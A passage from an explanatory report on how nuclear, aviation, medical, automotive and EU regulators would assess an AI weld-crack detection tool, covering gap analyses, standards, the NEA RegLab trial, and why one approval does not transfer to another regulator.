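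| US nuclear | The blind trial, if the inspection code allows the method | Evidence that the software meets nuclear quality rules | The tool as a substitute for a person, where the code requires one and the NRC has not approved an alternative |
| Canadian nuclear | The blind trial and data record | Evidence that the tool meets the standards named in the plant's licence | A foreign approval offered in place of evidence |
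| European aviation | The data record and operating envelope | Evidence from every stage of development | A good test score with no account of how the developer reached it |
| US medical devices | The test method and version records | Images from several hospitals, and results by patient group and scanner | All the weld results |
| Road vehicles | The data record and retraining procedure | An analysis of how a wrong output could cause a crash, and monitoring after sale | A detection rate that ignores traffic and weather |

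Only the nuclear regulators could use the trial result itself. For the other uses, the developer would need images of aircraft parts, patients or roads, so mainly the methods and software records would carry over.

### The US review of existing rules

In 2023, US nuclear plants used AI only for work unrelated to safety. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published that year by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that the rules did not explicitly address AI and that the requirements would depend on how it was used.

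The NRC began a fuller review in June 2023 and published it in October 2024. The Southwest Research Institute did the analysis, starting with the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations, often in more detail than the regulations themselves. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating AI.

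Of more than 500 guides, 71 had potential gaps, or about one in seven. The institute sorted the gaps into eight categories:

| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person does something AI could do. |
| Special computations | The guide gives too little help with evaluating calculations made by AI. |
| Testing before operation | The list of systems to test may omit AI, including how it fails. |
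| Control-room conditions | The guide protects the people in the room, but a plant that runs itself may only need to protect equipment. |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that people carry out the checks. |
| Safety software | The guide is adequate for software in general but may need additions for AI. |
| Radiation safety | The guide reserves tasks for certified professionals. |
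| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether operators should still train for tasks that AI performs. |

Periodic testing had the most guides, and it is probably the category that matters most for the weld tool.

The institute then looked for conflicts in the regulations. Most of the potential conflicts involved human actions, but most requirements don't specify that a person must complete the action. The regulations also leave the method of calculation open, except that models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to crack growth) must be based on physics. A plant could therefore use AI to find a crack but would need a physics-based model of the metal's toughness to judge whether the crack is dangerous.

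The NRC concluded that its framework is generally sufficient, with some areas that need clarification. Because this finding concerns the wording of documents, it suggests that few rules would forbid the weld tool but doesn't establish whether detecting 96 cracks out of 100 is enough. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), NRC official Matt Dennis similarly called the regulations fairly flexible, but said "it gets a little more nuanced" when someone has to verify qualities such as explainability.

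The institute recommended guidance on four subjects: data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing and documentation of AI calculations. It also suggested a pilot programme with a tool that the industry is likely to use. Dennis (2025) reports in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that an NRC working group has since discussed nine options for filling the gaps. The four it liked least were writing new regulations, relying on industry AI standards, revising the guides one by one, and changing nothing. The group preferred new guidance, ranging from a desk guide for inspectors to a single guide for all uses of AI, and wanted to begin with specific uses.

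Dennis also warns that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily judge whether an application is complete. He recommends holding meetings before the application and sharing drafts early. This is sensible, but it helps only the developer who attends the meeting, and the next applicant may have to ask the same questions again.

The NRC now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. The change affects searches for newer NRC guidance, but not what a developer has to prove. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026 and explains that both terms refer to the same technologies.

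### The British comparison

British regulators reached much the same conclusion in their workshops, where participants had to interpret general principles for each tool.

Reading a guide and discussing a real weld tool each uncovered problems that the other method would probably have missed. For example, a reader can notice a sentence that assumes a technician will do the check, and people discussing the tool can notice that its developers have no images of defect-free welds. Neither exercise established how much evidence is enough.

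Adelard advises ONR to build on its existing principles and guidance because AI standards are not yet mature enough to serve as a foundation. Many organisations have published AI principles, such as transparency and human oversight, but Adelard finds very little discussion of how an engineer would apply them. It proposes turning each principle into claims and dividing those into smaller claims until someone can name the evidence for each. For the weld tool, "transparency" might become the claim that a radiographer can see what the tool has marked. A smaller claim would be that the mark lies within 5 mm of the crack, which the developer could measure in the blind trial. Adelard cautions that a tool could meet all the principles and still be unsafe.

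ONR had not published its revised Safety Assessment Principles, the handbook for its inspectors, by the start of December 2026. It consulted on the draft from 27 July to 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December. Until then, a developer has to work with the old principles while monitoring the draft.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Their makers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documents and logs, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. They must also have a quality management system and monitor the product after sale.

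The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The weld tool could fall under the earlier date. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, includes safety components of critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and the Act's own list covers the supply of electricity. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The regulation's introduction excludes tools meant only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. Describing a crack detector as an efficiency aid probably wouldn't exempt its developer from the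 duties if a missed crack could hurt someone.

For this kind of use, the Act lets the maker assess its own compliance without an outside body. A nuclear regulator would gain little from the resulting declaration, but the technical documents behind it could be useful.

Tools already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same type and model. A developer who sells the first copy in November 2027 could keep selling the tool unchanged for years. The exemption protects existing customers, but it also gives the developer a reason not to fix a known weakness if the fix might count as a significant change.

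The amendments treat other industries differently:

- Machinery moves out of the Act's direct regime. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- Aviation stays under its own law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.
- Medical devices stay under the Act. Negotiators considered exempting them but decided against it, according to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement*. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit where product laws such as those for medical devices already give equal protection.

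In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time. The treatment of machinery supports this view, since much the same duties will return in another law.

The extra time is useful only if the technical standards are published. A system that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the matching legal duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026 and covers the AI supplier's quality management system. The others are still in development, so the weld tool's developer knows when the duties begin but not yet which tests will satisfy them.

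### Aviation's unfinished standards

In late 2025 EASA, the European aviation regulator, responded to the AI Act by proposing a general framework of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA also revised its concept paper, which gives developers more detailed advice, and took comments on the draft until 12 August 2026.

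EASA wants evidence from the whole development process, which it calls "learning assurance". The developer has to justify each of the requirements, the data, the choice of model, the training and the final tests. The runway-landing project tried out an early version of this process. A developer who kept only the final model and its score would have to reconstruct the other evidence, which may be impossible.

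The amount of evidence needed also depends on how people and AI share the work. EASA describes a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, AI processes information without taking part in decisions. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention in real time. If a radiographer looks at every image, the weld tool is probably at level 1. In the invented arrangement, level 2 seems a better fit because nobody looks at the unmarked images, so the tool in effect decides that those welds are sound.

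Industry is writing a separate standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. An American and a European standards body are producing it together, as SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324. They set up a joint committee in 2019 and in August 2025 were aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). A draft opened for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The document is still a draft, and the target is now 31 December 2026 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). The standard may not apply to an inspection tool that stays in the hangar, because it covers aeronautical systems and equipment.

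The FAA's position resembles the NRC's. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the FAA's existing powers cover AI in aircraft and air traffic control, but that its rules have gaps.

### Medical devices, road vehicles and general methods

For most medical devices, the FDA asks the manufacturer to show that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Nuclear regulators have no equivalent, because the weld tool's safety depends on the plant where it is used. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and represent the patients and equipment the device will encounter. It also asks how the device will fit into clinical work. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan, but no nuclear regulator is bound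 to accept it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It extends two older standards to AI, one on faults and the other on systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI from the vehicle's hazards, manage data sets throughout their life, and argue that the evidence is sufficient. It does not set a universal pass mark, so two manufacturers could follow it and choose different targets.

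Work on AI and functional safety (the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly) has also developed around the general standard IEC 61508. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for the first class, developers need additional methods to show the required properties for the second, and nobody yet knows of sufficient methods for the third. A fixed image classifier would probably belong in the second class. The report contains no requirements, and the standards bodies have been working on another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply some.

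The University of York's AMLAS method (*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, 2021) is a voluntary guide to building the argument. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment, and each produces evidence and a section of the safety case. Applied to the weld package, it would expose a gap at the second stage. The developer has shown a detection rate of 90%, but the package doesn't derive that figure from what a missed crack could do in the plant. AMLAS could also save work when the developer applies elsewhere, because a second regulator can see which claim each test supports, though it may still disagree with the argument.

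### Why approval doesn't transfer

CNSC, ONR and NRC say that acceptance by one does not bind the others. They point to differences in history, politics and law, and to experience with small reactors and digital controls, where each regulator did its own analysis. Their joint paper is not formal guidance in any of the three countries, so a developer can't cite it as a requirement that the tool has met.

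The legal tests differ too. A British licensee must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, even if the tool has met its detection target. The NRC generally presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with NRC regulations. ONR would want to see an analysis of whether a second radiographer would be worth the cost, but an American approval might not contain one.

Approval also depends on the other checks at the plant. The first regulator may have accepted the weld tool because a skilled team reviewed its marks and another inspection followed a year later. If the second plant has neither, the same software is riskier there.

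Even regulators with the same target can group the results differently. Suppose the trial had 50 cracks in stainless steel and 50 in carbon steel. The first regulator accepts 96 detections out of 100, but the second requires 90% detection at 95% confidence for each steel, which allows only one miss in 50. The tool missed four cracks, so it must have missed at least two in one of the steels and failed the second regulator's requirement. The developer now needs another trial.

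Before they pay for test pieces, developers can avoid some of this by asking every likely regulator how it would group the results. They should also record the result for each crack, along with the crack's size and position and the type of steel, so that a regulator that disagrees with the overall conclusion can recalculate the figures it needs.

Some reuse is possible. The Swedish qualification body accepted American test blocks for the Ringhals tool but still ran its own trials. In Britain, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that ONR plans to expand international collaboration to help deploy proven nuclear technologies efficiently. That could lead to more sharing of evidence, but the announced reforms mainly concern reactors and include no commitment to recognise foreign approvals of AI tools.

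### The Nuclear Energy Agency's joint trial

The most direct attempt to bring nuclear regulators closer on AI is the International RegLab Project, run by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Sefta and Smeatham (2025), in *International Regulatory Sandbox*, trace the project to the British pilot of 2023 and say it runs from March 2025 to September 2027. Regulators from Canada, France, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States support it, along with a South Korean research institute.

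The first trial considered a hypothetical tool that monitors plant data in real time and flags anything unusual. Participants developed a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards against the misuse of nuclear material, and environmental protection, then examined it in two workshops. About 30 regulators, licensees, vendors and technologists attended the workshop in Toronto in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

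NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, published in April 2026, identifies two main difficulties. The first is explainability, or showing why a model produced an output. Participants wanted explanations that could be measured and audited, but agreed that a tool whose failure could seriously affect safety would also need several independent layers of protection. The second is showing that the data are representative and well managed, which the amount of data alone does not prove.

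Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) suggests using fixed rules or a physics model to confirm the AI's output, and tight limits to stop the tool from working outside the conditions it was trained on. Participants also saw benefits in giving regulators access to live plant data, but worried that it might shift legal responsibility. If an inspector can see the same warning as the operator, for instance, people may ask afterwards why the inspector did nothing.

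These findings agree with what British and American regulators had already said. Because the trial used a hypothetical tool, it could not show whether the regulators would reach the same decision on a real one. Its most useful recommendation for reusing evidence is probably a common structure for metadata, the information that describes a data set. If every data record gave the sensor, plant state and labelling method in the same form, a second regulator could check it without asking the developer to rewrite it. The regulators could still disagree about whether the data were sufficient.

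Regulators could go further by sharing a test. NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* reports that contributors to a panel discussion, including Canadian, German and US nuclear bodies, stressed the need for internationally coordinated benchmarking. For weld inspection, several countries could contribute images of known cracks to a collection that developers never see. Each regulator could then apply its own pass mark to the same results. Someone would have to fund the collection, keep it secret, and add new images before developers learned too much about it from repeated tests.

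### Goals or fixed targets

Goal-setting rules allow new methods, but the first applicant has to find out what evidence is enough. A small developer may be unable to afford that, and two inspectors could reasonably want different amounts.

A fixed target makes planning easier. The weld tool's developer can calculate how many cracks a trial needs and stop spending money if the tool is far below the target. But a target can discourage improvements that take little effort. Suppose lowering the tool's threshold would let it find 98 cracks in every 100 instead of 96, but would increase the marks on sound welds from 60 to 80. Under a fixed 90% requirement, the developer would not need to make this change. A British licensee would have to consider whether finding two more cracks in every 100 justifies reviewing 20 more images per 2,000.

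Rules that prescribe methods become outdated faster than rules that prescribe results. US rules, for example, have long required people to inspect railway track by eye at fixed intervals. A railway with a camera system that finds more defects would still have to send inspectors unless the regulator granted an exemption. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. That advice predates most modern neural networks and gives no useful guidance on a crack detector.

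An old restriction may still have a good reason. The NRC insists on physics-based models of emergency cooling, which would exclude a learned model even if it matched every available test more closely than they do. Accidents can create conditions outside the range of those tests, and a physical law is more likely to hold there than a pattern learned from data.

For inspection tools, engineers already agree on how to measure detection, so it seems best to fix the target and leave the choice of method open. Other tools, such as one that advises operators during an accident, have no comparable measure, and a numerical target chosen now could be badly wrong. Goal-setting is safer for these tools, though slower for the developer. Regulators and licensees could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the cases they have accepted, in enough detail for others to follow. Ringhals would be a good first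 case, if the published version included the number of flaws in the blind trial.
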